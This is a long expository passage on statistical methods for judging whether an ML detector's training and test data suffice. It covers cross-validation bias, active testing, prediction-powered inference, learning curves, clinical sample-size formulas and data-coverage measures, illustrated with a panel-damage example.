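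When scores scatter this much, trying several methods can easily produce a good result by chance. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have beaten 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of settings. With all 12 sessions the scores stayed between 44% and 52%, but with only four sessions the best reached 71%.

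Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, investigated the source of such inflated scores. They generated pure noise, with 50 random features per example and two arbitrary classes, and varied the sample from 20 to 1,000 examples. When they chose features and settings using all the data before cross-validating, the average accuracy was above 50% even with 1,000 examples. Choosing features this way inflated accuracy far more than choosing settings did. The chosen features separate the classes partly through chance patterns in the whole data set, which includes the examples later used for testing.

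Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating every modelling choice inside each round, using only that round's training examples. In the same experiments, average estimated accuracy stayed at about 50% for every sample size, both with nested cross-validation and with a separate test set. Vabalas and colleagues also surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, and found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size). Either biased validation or selective publication could explain this.

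Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the effects of such mistakes on 2,047 real tabular data sets. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.115 with 50 examples and by 0.048 with 1,000. Rescaling the inputs using the whole data set, a mistake that textbooks often warn about, added only 0.005 with 50 examples. Rescaling doesn't use the labels, so it does little to help the model fit chance patterns. Choosing features using all the data had a noticeable effect mainly when there were many features per example, as in the noise experiments.

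Intervals computed from cross-validation are also too narrow. The common method treats the scores from different folds as independent, although the folds share most of their training data. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals from five folds contained the reference accuracy only 55% of the time. This figure probably overstates the shortfall, because his reference came from the other half of each data set and was about as noisy as the estimate under test. Even a perfect 95% interval would have contained it only about 83% of the time.

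Using more folds hardly reduces the variance of a cross-validation estimate. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 250 examples, going from five folds to 250 (one example per fold) reduced the variance by about 3%. Repeating five-fold cross-validation with new random splits could have reduced it by no more than that. With two folds, doubling the number of examples more than halved the variance.

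Cross-validation can still make good use of scarce data. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), which covers training sets of as few as five examples, concludes that cross-validation reduces the variance of benchmark results "surprisingly well". But the firm has to keep all photographs of one panel in the same fold. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that related records in different folds can make a model look better than it is.

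### Choosing which cases to label

A firm with many unlabelled photographs can estimate its detector's error better from a few labels if it chooses carefully which photographs to label, a method called active testing. The usual approach is to label more of the photographs the detector is likely to get wrong, then weight the results so that these don't count for too much.

Suppose the firm has 10,000 unlabelled photographs and can afford to label 100. The detector is unsure about a tenth of them and gets 25% of those wrong. It is sure about the rest and gets 0.5% of those wrong. The true error rate is then 2.95%. If the firm labels 100 at random, its estimate has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. If it labels 50 from each group and computes

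0.1 × (error rate when unsure) + 0.9 × (error rate when sure),

the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points. A random sample would need about 240 labels to do as well. Without the weights, the firm would expect to report an error rate of about 12.8%.

The method fails when the detector makes confident mistakes and the firm has hardly looked for them. With 95 labels in the unsure group and five in the other, the standard deviation is 2.9 points, which is worse than random sampling. The detector would usually make no errors on those five photographs, but a single error would add 18 points to the estimate. The firm therefore has to label a reasonable number of cases from every group, including those it expects to be easy.

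Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, applied active selection to simulations of aircraft-style control systems. They trained a statistical model to predict which operating conditions were safe, and at each step simulated the conditions expected to change that model most. In their case studies, this predicted safety more accurately than existing techniques. They chose simulations to map the safe conditions, so the share that failed doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in use.

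Selection can also use machine-made labels. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) uses several predictive models to label the cases, then sends each case to a human with a probability proportional to the remaining uncertainty.

### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

The firm might ask a large vision model to judge whether the detector was right on thousands of photographs. The judge would make mistakes of its own, so the firm can't simply report its verdicts. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct them:

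estimate = H + λ × (M_all − M_few).

Here H is the detector's error rate according to the human labels, M_few is its error rate according to the judge on the same photographs, M_all is its error rate according to the judge on the large unlabelled set, and λ is a weight. For example, humans might find four errors in 100 photographs, while the judge reports eight errors in those 100 and an error rate of 7% on 5,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4% + (7% − 8%) = 3%. The judge reported a higher error rate on the small sample than on the large one, which suggests that the small sample was slightly harder.

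If both sets come from the same population, M_all and M_few are equal on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the judge is. A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. Suppose machine labels are unlimited, the detector's true error rate is 3%, and the judge catches 80% of the detector's mistakes but also flags 5% of its correct answers. Setting λ = 1 would make the variance 81% higher than with the human labels alone. The best λ, about one third, would make it 24% lower, so 100 human labels would give the same precision as about 132 without the judge. The gain is small because errors are rare and most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

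In practice, the firm has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, this version improves on n human labels alone only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. If the machine labels carry no information, using them with 20 human labels raises the variance by about 5%. Their result challenges an earlier claim that this version always improves on human labels alone, which is true only for large samples.

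They then drew small samples from a large data set of protein-structure predictions, using its overall average as the truth. With a correlation of 0.81, the formula predicted an improvement from only four labels, but on the real data the method needed about ten. A more careful version, which estimates λ on one half of the labels and applies it to the other, needed about 20. The simpler version's intervals were also too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the truth 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the human labels alone. A firm that can guess the quality of its judge beforehand can calculate whether the method will help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of human labels needed.

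### Combining simulated and real trials

Robot makers have a similar problem, because real trials take longer than simulated ones. They can use the same formula, with a simulator in place of the judge. Statisticians call this method control variates, and Mani and colleagues point out that work on it from 1981 found the same penalty for estimating λ.

Suppose the firm builds a robot to photograph panels and runs 40 real trials, 32 of which succeed. It recreates the same 40 conditions in a simulator, where 36 succeed, and then simulates 10,000 more conditions drawn from the same population, with a success rate of 85%. The 40 conditions were apparently easier than average, so the estimate should come down from 80%. How far depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials:

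| | Simulation succeeds | Simulation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real trial succeeds | 31 | 1 |
| Real trial fails | 5 | 3 |

The correlation in this table is 0.46 and the best λ is 0.61, which gives an estimate of 80% − 0.61 × 5% ≈ 77%. If that correlation is right, the variance falls by 21%, as if the firm had run about 51 real trials instead of 40.

More simulation would hardly improve on this. Even with unlimited simulated trials, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation. For 40 real trials to give the precision of 160, the correlation would have to be 0.87. If real failures come from something the simulator leaves out, such as a slippery floor, the correlation may be close to zero, and a million simulated trials would add almost nothing. The firm can find this out only by running the same conditions in simulation and in reality. A simulator that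 matches the overall real success rate but fails in different trials is of little use as a control variate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

These methods reveal little about failures that never appear in the human-labelled or real trials. Developers of self-driving cars can wait for rare failures to appear over millions of miles, but the maker of a new system may need an estimate before release. One option is to record how close each test came to failing and extrapolate from the closest cases.

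Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for harmful answers. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful one. They estimated p for every test query and converted it to a score,

s = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many populations each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

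For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. From the first threshold to the second, −ln p falls by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably produce no harmful answers.

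They tested the forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from 2024. When they forecast the highest p among 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were within that range. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a system look safer than it is. The method forecast too low a value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

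A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer can still use the forecast to judge whether a failure is likely to appear after release. The main assumption is that queries after release come from the same population as the test queries. People trying to misuse a model break this assumption by adapting their queries to whatever works. The experiments also extended to at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while widely used models receive billions.

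The ten highest scores also have to reflect whatever causes the rarest failures. Testers could similarly use the damage detector's score to measure how close it came to missing each damaged panel. This might forecast misses of increasingly faint dents, but it would not forecast a failure caused by glare, wet paint and a hairline crack together if photographs without that combination show no sign of that failure.

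## Controlled experiments: telling whether the training data are enough

A good estimate of the detector's error rate does not show whether more training photographs would lower it. An error rate of 3% might be as low as this kind of photograph allows, or it might fall by half with twice the data. Researchers test ways of telling these cases apart by hiding most of a large data set, using the rest to forecast whether more data would lower the error rate, and checking the forecast against the hidden part.

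### Learning curves

A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. To draw one, the firm trains the detector from scratch on random subsets of increasing size and tests each version on the same photographs. It then fits a formula, usually a power law plus a floor:

error(n) = c + a × n^(−b).

Here n is the number of training examples, c is the error that would remain however much similar data were added, and b sets how quickly the error approaches c.

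Suppose versions trained on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 photographs make 18, 12 and 9 mistakes on the 300 test photographs. The first doubling removes six mistakes and the second removes three. If each further doubling removes half as many as the one before, they will remove three more in total, leaving a floor of six mistakes, or 2%. The fitted curve for the error rate is 2% + 20/n, where n is the number of training photographs, so reaching 2.5% would take 4,000 photographs.

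This forecast is fragile. The table shows what happens if the middle version makes one mistake more or one fewer.

| Mistakes with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 photographs | Fitted floor | Photographs needed for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 12, 9 | 2.0% | 4,000 |
| 18, 11, 9 | 2.7% | No number is enough |
| 18, 13, 9 | Below zero | About 2,700 |

With a fresh test set of 300, chance would move a count of 12 by about 3.4 in either direction. Testing every version on the same photographs cancels some of this noise, but the random choice of training subsets adds more. The firm can reduce the noise in the curve by using more sizes and averaging over several subsets of each size. It should draw the curve by cross-validation within its training photographs and save the test set for the error bound.

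### Forecasts checked against hidden data

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Lucas, Acuna and colleagues tested such forecasts on image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel). They fitted four formulas to results from part of each data set and compared the forecasts with the scores reached with larger parts. The table gives the typical forecasting error, in percentage points of the score, for the power law and an arctangent curve.

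| Data set | Images used for the fit | Power law | Arctangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | 39.0 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 (50%) | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet | About 125,000 (10%) | 23.9 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet | About 600,000 (50%) | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Road scenes | 700 (10%) | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Road scenes | 3,500 (50%) | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The arctangent was often the worst guide to how much data to collect, even though it looks like the better choice. Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet took about 900,000 images, but the arctangent curve fitted to a tenth of the data gave an estimate of about 4.5 million. Learning curves are nearly flat near a demanding target, so a small error in the forecast score becomes a large error in the estimated number of images. Even with 600,000 images available, errors of 1 to 6 percentage points in accuracy led to errors of 120,000 to 310,000 images in the estimated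 requirement.

The power law usually erred the other way, underestimating how much data was needed. When Lucas and colleagues used it to simulate a single round of data collection on ImageNet, they gathered as little as 43% of the images needed. Collecting in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each raised this to 85%. They also tried aiming slightly above the target, by a margin tuned on CIFAR-10, and with five rounds this was enough to reach every ImageNet target. With only one round, the same margin led to collecting at least 24 times the images needed on one road-segmentation task.

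The maintenance firm would therefore do better to buy photographs in several batches than to rely on one long forecast. The simulation somewhat favored the method because it took scores from a smooth curve through measured points instead of retraining a model each time.

### Curves that rise

All four formulas assume that error keeps falling, and that each extra example helps less than the one before. LCDB 1.0, an earlier collection of learning curves, concluded that the large majority behave this way. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured the curves at four times as many training-set sizes and compared every pair of sizes instead of only neighbouring ones. They trained each learner 25 times per size and counted a departure from this pattern only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

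On 72 carefully chosen data sets, 14.3% of the curves broke at least one of the two assumptions, compared with 8.1% in the older collection under the same tests. Error rose significantly at some point on 11.1% of curves, and on 7.1% it ended significantly above an earlier level. The tests could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

The share of ill-behaved curves varied widely by type of learner. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests, 27.9% for simple neural networks and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that separates classes with a straight boundary. That method's error peaks when there are about as many training examples as input features. A firm with 500 features that stopped at 500 examples might conclude that more data does harm, even though the error would soon have fallen with more examples.

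Standardizing the inputs largely fixed the problem for neural networks, but rescaling did little for most other learners. Formulas fitted the rising curves much less well, with squared errors typically more than ten times as large. The data were tables rather than photographs and the learners used default settings, so the percentages may not apply to an image detector. Still, one flat or rising stretch of a curve is weak evidence that a learner has had enough data.

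### Sample-size formulas for medical models

A learning curve needs some data to start from, but medical researchers often have to say how many patients they will recruit before they have any. They long relied on a rule of thumb of ten events per parameter. An event is a patient who has the outcome, and a parameter is one number the model has to fit. Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020), offer a calculation for regression models instead. For a yes-or-no outcome it takes three inputs:

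- P, the number of parameters the researchers will consider, including any they later drop.
- φ, the share of patients expected to have the outcome.
- R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain. For yes-or-no outcomes its maximum is below 1, and only 0.33 when φ is 5%.

The sample then has to be large enough to meet four criteria:

1. The estimate of φ is within 5 percentage points of the truth, which takes (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ) patients.
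2. Predicted probabilities are on average within E of the true ones, where E is usually 5 points. This takes exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln P − ln E)/0.544] patients.
3. The model needs little shrinkage. Models trained on small samples give predictions that are too extreme, and the shrinkage factor S is what one would multiply their coefficients by to correct this. Keeping S at 0.9 or above takes P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)] patients.
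4. The model's fit to its own training data, as a share of the maximum R², is at most 0.05 better than its fit to new patients.

One of their examples is a model to predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, with φ = 5%, P = 30 and R² = 0.05. The third criterion gives

30 / [−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.05/0.9)] = 30 / 0.005716 ≈ 5,249 women.

The other criteria require 73, 544 and about 1,800 women, so the study needs the largest figure, 5,249. About 263 of these women would develop the condition, which gives 8.75 events per parameter. Cutting the list to 20 parameters reduces the required sample to 3,500 women.

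The main weakness is that researchers have to guess R². If it were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the third criterion would require only 2,548 women. A different criterion can also become the strictest. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* gives an example with 19 parameters and an R² of 0.356, in which the third criterion requires 378 patients and the fourth requires 488.

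The shrinkage criterion also describes an average over all the samples a team might draw. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, simulated 500 samples of the recommended size in each of eight scenarios. Overfitting was slight on average. Methods that pull coefficients towards zero reduced it further, but made performance vary more from sample to sample. A team with one sample could therefore get a model that overfits more than the average, even if it followed the recommendation.

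Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, therefore propose a stricter requirement, called assurance, that the sample be large enough for at least 80% of models trained on samples of that size to meet the target. They compared methods on a case with ten predictors and an outcome in 6.3% of patients. Two programs applied an assurance requirement to the same measure of overfitting, but one recommended 940 patients and the other 3,510. Across all the methods and targets they tried, the recommended sample size for ordinary logistic regression ranged from about 200 to 6,000 patients.

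### Do the formulas work for flexible learners?

Counting parameters makes little sense for a neural network. With one million parameters and the other inputs from the pre-eclampsia example, the third criterion would require 175 million patients. Some researchers have instead entered the number of predictors, hoping the result would be about right for machine learning. Two recent tests of this approach gave opposite results.

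Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, fitted a model to the records of 217,216 heart patients, treated its predicted probabilities of death as the truth, and simulated new outcomes from them. They could then measure how far the predictions of a model trained on a small sample were from the true probabilities. The formula in the second criterion gives a sample size of 1,182 patients for an average error of 2 percentage points.

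Logistic regression met that target, with an error of 1.56 points when the true model was a logistic regression. Boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, had an error of 2.37 points when the true model was a boosted one, and needed about 2,000 patients to get below 2 points. Random forests were still off by 5.24 points with 15,105 patients, even when the true model was a random forest. More data may not fix this. These forests set the probability of death to the share of trees that predicted it, which was often exactly zero because deaths were rare.

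Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* that the regression formulas greatly overestimate how many records ensemble models need. They used 13 health data sets with hundreds of thousands to millions of records. The target was 85% of the AUC that the same method reached on the full data, where AUC is a ranking score that is 0.5 for guessing. For one kind of boosting and a required certainty of 80%, the median overestimate was about 44-fold. On one set of COVID-19 records, 670 patients were enough, but the formula gave 19,168.

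The two studies set very different targets. If a model trained on the full data has an AUC of 0.80, a target of 85% of that is 0.68, which keeps only 60% of the improvement over guessing. If the full-data AUC were 0.58, the target would be below the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC also measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a model can meet the target even if its probabilities are badly wrong. A firm that wants to sort photographs for inspectors might accept the smaller sample, but one that will act on a stated probability of damage should not.

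Mitsakakis and colleagues also built their own calculator from these data sets. Its median error in the same setting was 16.5%, but half the data sets had errors outside the range from −63% to +223%. Neither approach can replace a learning curve once the first data arrive.

### Refitting on resampled data

A model's average error can be steady even when its predictions for individual cases depend heavily on which examples it was trained on. To check for this, the firm draws 2,000 photographs at random from its 2,000, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats the whole training procedure on this bootstrap sample and records the new detector's probability of damage for each photograph. After a hundred or so repetitions, the firm can see how much the predictions for each photograph vary.

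For example, a simple model might predict a panel's chance of damage as the share of panels of the same type that were damaged. If four of 20 were damaged, it predicts 20%, and the refitted predictions have a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. If 16 of 80 were damaged, the prediction is still 20%, but the standard deviation falls to 4.5 points.

Large movements show that the data do not settle the answer for this learning algorithm. More examples of that type would usually help, and so might a simpler model. However, some of the movement may come from random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights, which Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that larger samples do not fully remove. Retraining several times on the same 2,000 photographs shows how large that part is. (Disagreement among models can also serve as a warning about a single new photograph.)

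Small movements between refits are weaker evidence, because refits can agree and still be wrong. If none of the 20 panels was damaged, every refit predicts a damage rate of exactly 0%, although the exact binomial upper bound is 13.9%. Refits also agree when the model is too simple. In simulations by Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues, logistic regression with only straight-line effects was off by an average of 4.29 points with 2,922 heart-failure patients and 4.04 points with 10,448. Its error hardly varied between samples of the larger size, yet a version that allowed curved effects was off by only 1.45 points. If the firm has ten photographs of each panel, it has to resample whole panels rather than single photographs, or the refits will agree too closely.

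### Training until the bound is low enough

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using the safety target to judge whether there are enough data. Developers train the system, compute an error bound, and compare it with the limit set by the whole product's safety analysis. If the bound is too high, they add training data, especially difficult "edge cases", and repeat. Kaindl and Kramer call this use of statistics heuristic and warn that adding edge cases may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same population.

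The firm can avoid that problem by calculating the bound from a separate, randomly drawn test set. It can then add any data to the training set, because the binomial proof requires no assumptions about the training data.

Repeated checking is a more serious problem, which Kaindl and Kramer do not discuss. Suppose the target is an error rate below 5%, and the firm tests each new version on 59 fresh photographs, stopping when a version makes no mistakes. If the added data do not help and the true error rate stays at 5%, each version has a 4.8% chance of passing. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one passes is 39%, and if the firm keeps testing indefinitely, one will eventually pass. The bound is valid for any single round chosen in advance, but not for the round at which the firm stops.

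As with the 20 versions of the detector, the firm can correct for this by dividing δ among the rounds. With at most ten rounds, each gets 0.5% and needs 104 error-free photographs instead of 59. If the firm can't set the number of rounds in advance, it can give round k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 5%. The first round then needs 72 error-free photographs and the tenth needs 151.

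Ten rounds can share one set of 104 photographs if the developers learn only that a version failed, and not which photographs it got wrong. The loop may also never end, because if the learning curve has a floor of 2%, no amount of similar data will bring the error rate down to a target of 1%.

### Conditions missing from every subset

Learning curves and refits reuse photographs the firm already has. None of these shows a panel at night, so no subset or bootstrap sample can include one. The loop adds new batches, but it helps only if they include what the old ones lacked. The learning curve could level off, a hundred refits could agree, and the loop could stop with a valid bound, but these results would apply only to daytime work. Sample-size formulas have the same limitation, because φ and R² describe the population the researchers plan to sample.

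## Controlled experiments: measuring what the data leave out

The firm has to compare its photographs with an outside reference to discover that they include no night work. The obvious choice is the operational design domain, which lists night work among the conditions the detector must handle. Researchers have developed several measures of data coverage based on this comparison and tested whether low coverage predicts error.

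### Counting combinations of conditions

The firm first chooses factors that might matter and splits each into a few values. Suppose it uses three: light (day or night), surface (dry or wet) and panel (sound, dented or burned). Some failures depend on a combination of values, such as a burn on a wet panel, so testers count combinations of t values, each from a different factor. The t-way combinatorial coverage of a data set D is

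CC_t(D) = (t-way combinations that occur in D) / (t-way combinations that are possible).

Suppose the firm's training photographs were all taken by day and show all three kinds of panel dry, but only sound and dented panels wet. For t = 2, the count is:

| Factors paired | Possible pairs | Pairs present | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and surface | 4 | 2 | Night with dry, night with wet |
| Light and panel | 6 | 3 | Night with each kind of panel |
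| Surface and panel | 6 | 5 | Wet with burned |
| All | 16 | 10 | |

Two-way coverage is 10/16, or 62.5%. Three-way coverage is lower, at 5 of 12 combinations, or 42%.

The method comes from software testing. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, cite evidence that interactions between two, three or four components cause most software faults. Testers can therefore skip most of the larger combinations. Ten factors with four values each have over a million combinations but only 720 pairs of values, and one test covers 45 of those pairs.

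In the firm's example, six well-chosen photographs could cover all 16 pairs. But they might not include a burn on a wet panel by day, because covering every pair doesn't require covering every combination of three values. A pair also counts as covered after a single photograph, and one correct answer supports an upper bound of only 95% on the error rate.

A second measure, set-difference coverage, compares two data sets with each other instead of with every possible combination:

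SDCC_t(T, S) = (t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (t-way combinations in T).

Suppose S is the firm's training set and T is a new batch of night photographs showing dry sound panels, dry dented panels and wet sound panels. T contains seven pairs, and the training set lacks the four that involve night, so SDCC₂(T, S) is 4/7, or 57%. In the other direction, the night batch lacks seven of the ten training pairs, so SDCC₂(S, T) is 70%.

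### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined whether these measures predict error. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and a "region".

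The region came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The researchers reduced the compressed images to points on a plane and divided the plane into 25 squares. An image counted as covered if all six of its pairs of values occurred in the training data.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Share covered | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, not covered | Training pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from training |
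|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 98% | 96% | 81% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 96% | 76% | 51% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 83% | 49% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 79% | 31% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 75% | 24% | 9% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 68% | 21% | 9% | 28% | 9% |

The network classified uncovered images less accurately than covered ones at every rotation angle. At 45 degrees, it got 49% of covered images right and 18% of uncovered ones. But coverage was poor evidence that the network would classify an image correctly. At 90 degrees, 68% of the images still counted as covered, and the network got only 21% of those right, compared with 99% for upright digits.

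The last two columns show that as accuracy fell, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily, but the share of rotated pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. This is a further problem because the second share is the direct measure of what the training data leave out.

The result also depended on the region factor, which Cody and colleagues added because the loop and ink factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. Without it, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared in their initial experiments. They also defined the regions using images from every angle, so the measure already included information about the shift it was meant to detect. Two of the factors depend on the correct digit, so the method can check a labelled test set but cannot sort a new, unlabelled image.

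Another experiment used coverage to choose training data. The test images were rotated by 30 to 60 degrees. A network trained on three angles (0, 15 and 30 degrees) was 85% accurate on the covered images, compared with 75% for a network trained on 15 degrees alone. It also left only 232 of the 30,000 test images uncovered, compared with 1,337. However, the three-angle network had a third more training images, and some of them were rotated by 30 degrees, like part of the test set, so better coverage may not explain the whole gain.

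Retraining the upright network only on uncovered images did not improve its average accuracy. Adding uncovered images to a random sample made the results worse, whereas adding images from the regions around them helped. A firm that finds a gap should therefore collect ordinary photographs from that condition, not just the oddest ones. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) also reports mixed results from using coverage to choose which examples to label. Its best method, which combined coverage with the model's uncertainty, came first in six comparisons, while an established method based on disagreement among several models came first in seven.

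### Coverage inside the network

Many researchers have measured coverage inside the network instead of in the data. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's internal units that at least one test input activates above a set level. It is modeled on a common measure for ordinary software, the share of a program's code that the tests run.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) disputed the value of structural coverage measures. Earlier work had found that tests with high coverage exposed many faults, but it had generated those tests by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network. Li and colleagues argued that the tests probably exposed faults because of this search, not because of their high coverage. In their first experiments with natural images, they found no correlation between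 a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong.

Cody and colleagues replied that their rotated digits clearly falsify this finding. They had measured the data rather than the network's internal units, but argued that measuring the data amounts to measuring the input layer. The reply is not convincing, because the two experiments made different comparisons and both results can be correct. Li and colleagues compared test sets of natural images using units inside the network, while Cody and colleagues compared upright digits with rotated ones using factors they had chosen.

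Later experiments support Li and colleagues on internal units. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used four image data sets and five networks. They grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault, so that a test set could not score well by repeating the same mistake. Coverage of internal units did not correlate with the number of faults found in natural images, but the variety of the test images did. They measured variety by the volume that the images' features span, using features from a separate, pretrained network.

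Neuron coverage is also easy to achieve. *NPC* (2022) cites an experiment in which a few inputs reached 100%. A newer version measures how widely the units' outputs vary, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, showed that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests.

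*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) got better results by fitting a separate prediction formula for each network. Across seven networks and six image sets, several coverage scores were strongly related to the share of faults a test set detects, but the shape of the relationship varied widely between networks. After fitting, a measure based on a learned description of the inputs predicted that share with a typical error of 18 percentage points, compared with 9 points for a measure based on deliberately damaging the network and checking whether the tests detect the damage. The fitting uses only the training set, so the predictions apply to inputs from the same population.

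For the maintenance firm, this is the main limitation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. A detector trained on daytime data may have no units that respond specifically to night conditions, so daytime tests could activate every unit.

### Learned features

An algorithm might choose better factors than a person. Cody and Freeman tried this with metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. They used six public tabular data sets and three kinds of classifier. For each classifier, they separated the test cases it got right from those it got wrong and computed how many of the training combinations were missing from each group. They intended a larger difference between the groups to indicate that coverage anticipated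 error better.

The best learned features did better than the original ones in 10 of 18 comparisons, about the same in five and worse in three, all of them on a data set of rice grains.

This is weak evidence that coverage can predict mistakes. The groups differ in size, and a smaller group contains fewer combinations regardless of what its cases are like. On the rice data, a 92%-accurate classifier gets about 700 test cases right and 60 wrong, so the wrong cases would lack more of the training combinations even if the mistakes were random. This size effect would grow with accuracy, which may explain why the measure seemed to work better for more accurate classifiers. Cody and Freeman also fitted the transformations to all the data, including the test cases and their labels.

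### Complete data and representative data

A data set is complete if every relevant combination occurs in it, and representative if the combinations occur as often as they will in use. As in the hailstorm example, the mix of cases can change the measured error even when no class is missing. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a classifier that recognizes cats better than dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% when the test set is mostly cats and 86% when it is mostly dogs.

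Two studies from the German Aerospace Center examined these properties separately, using simulations of systems that help aircraft avoid collisions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) studied completeness in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They divided the aircraft's relative altitude into 100 bands, its climb rate into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 combinations. They then removed the combinations they judged irrelevant. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 53 feet per second cannot close a gap of 1,000 feet in ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which is riskier because an aircraft can reverse direction.

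That left 76,416 combinations. The data had 1.97 million rows, but they filled only 2,001 combinations, or 2.6%. The original experiments were not designed to cover every combination. The useful output is the list of empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. Stefani and colleagues note that filling a combination shows only that someone tested it, not that the system behaved correctly.

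For representativeness, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared the distribution of each measurement with a target distribution. They first tried the chi-squared test, which an earlier aviation trial had used. If bin i should contain a share pᵢ of n rows and actually contains a share qᵢ, the test computes

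χ² = n × Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

and rejects the data if the result is too large.

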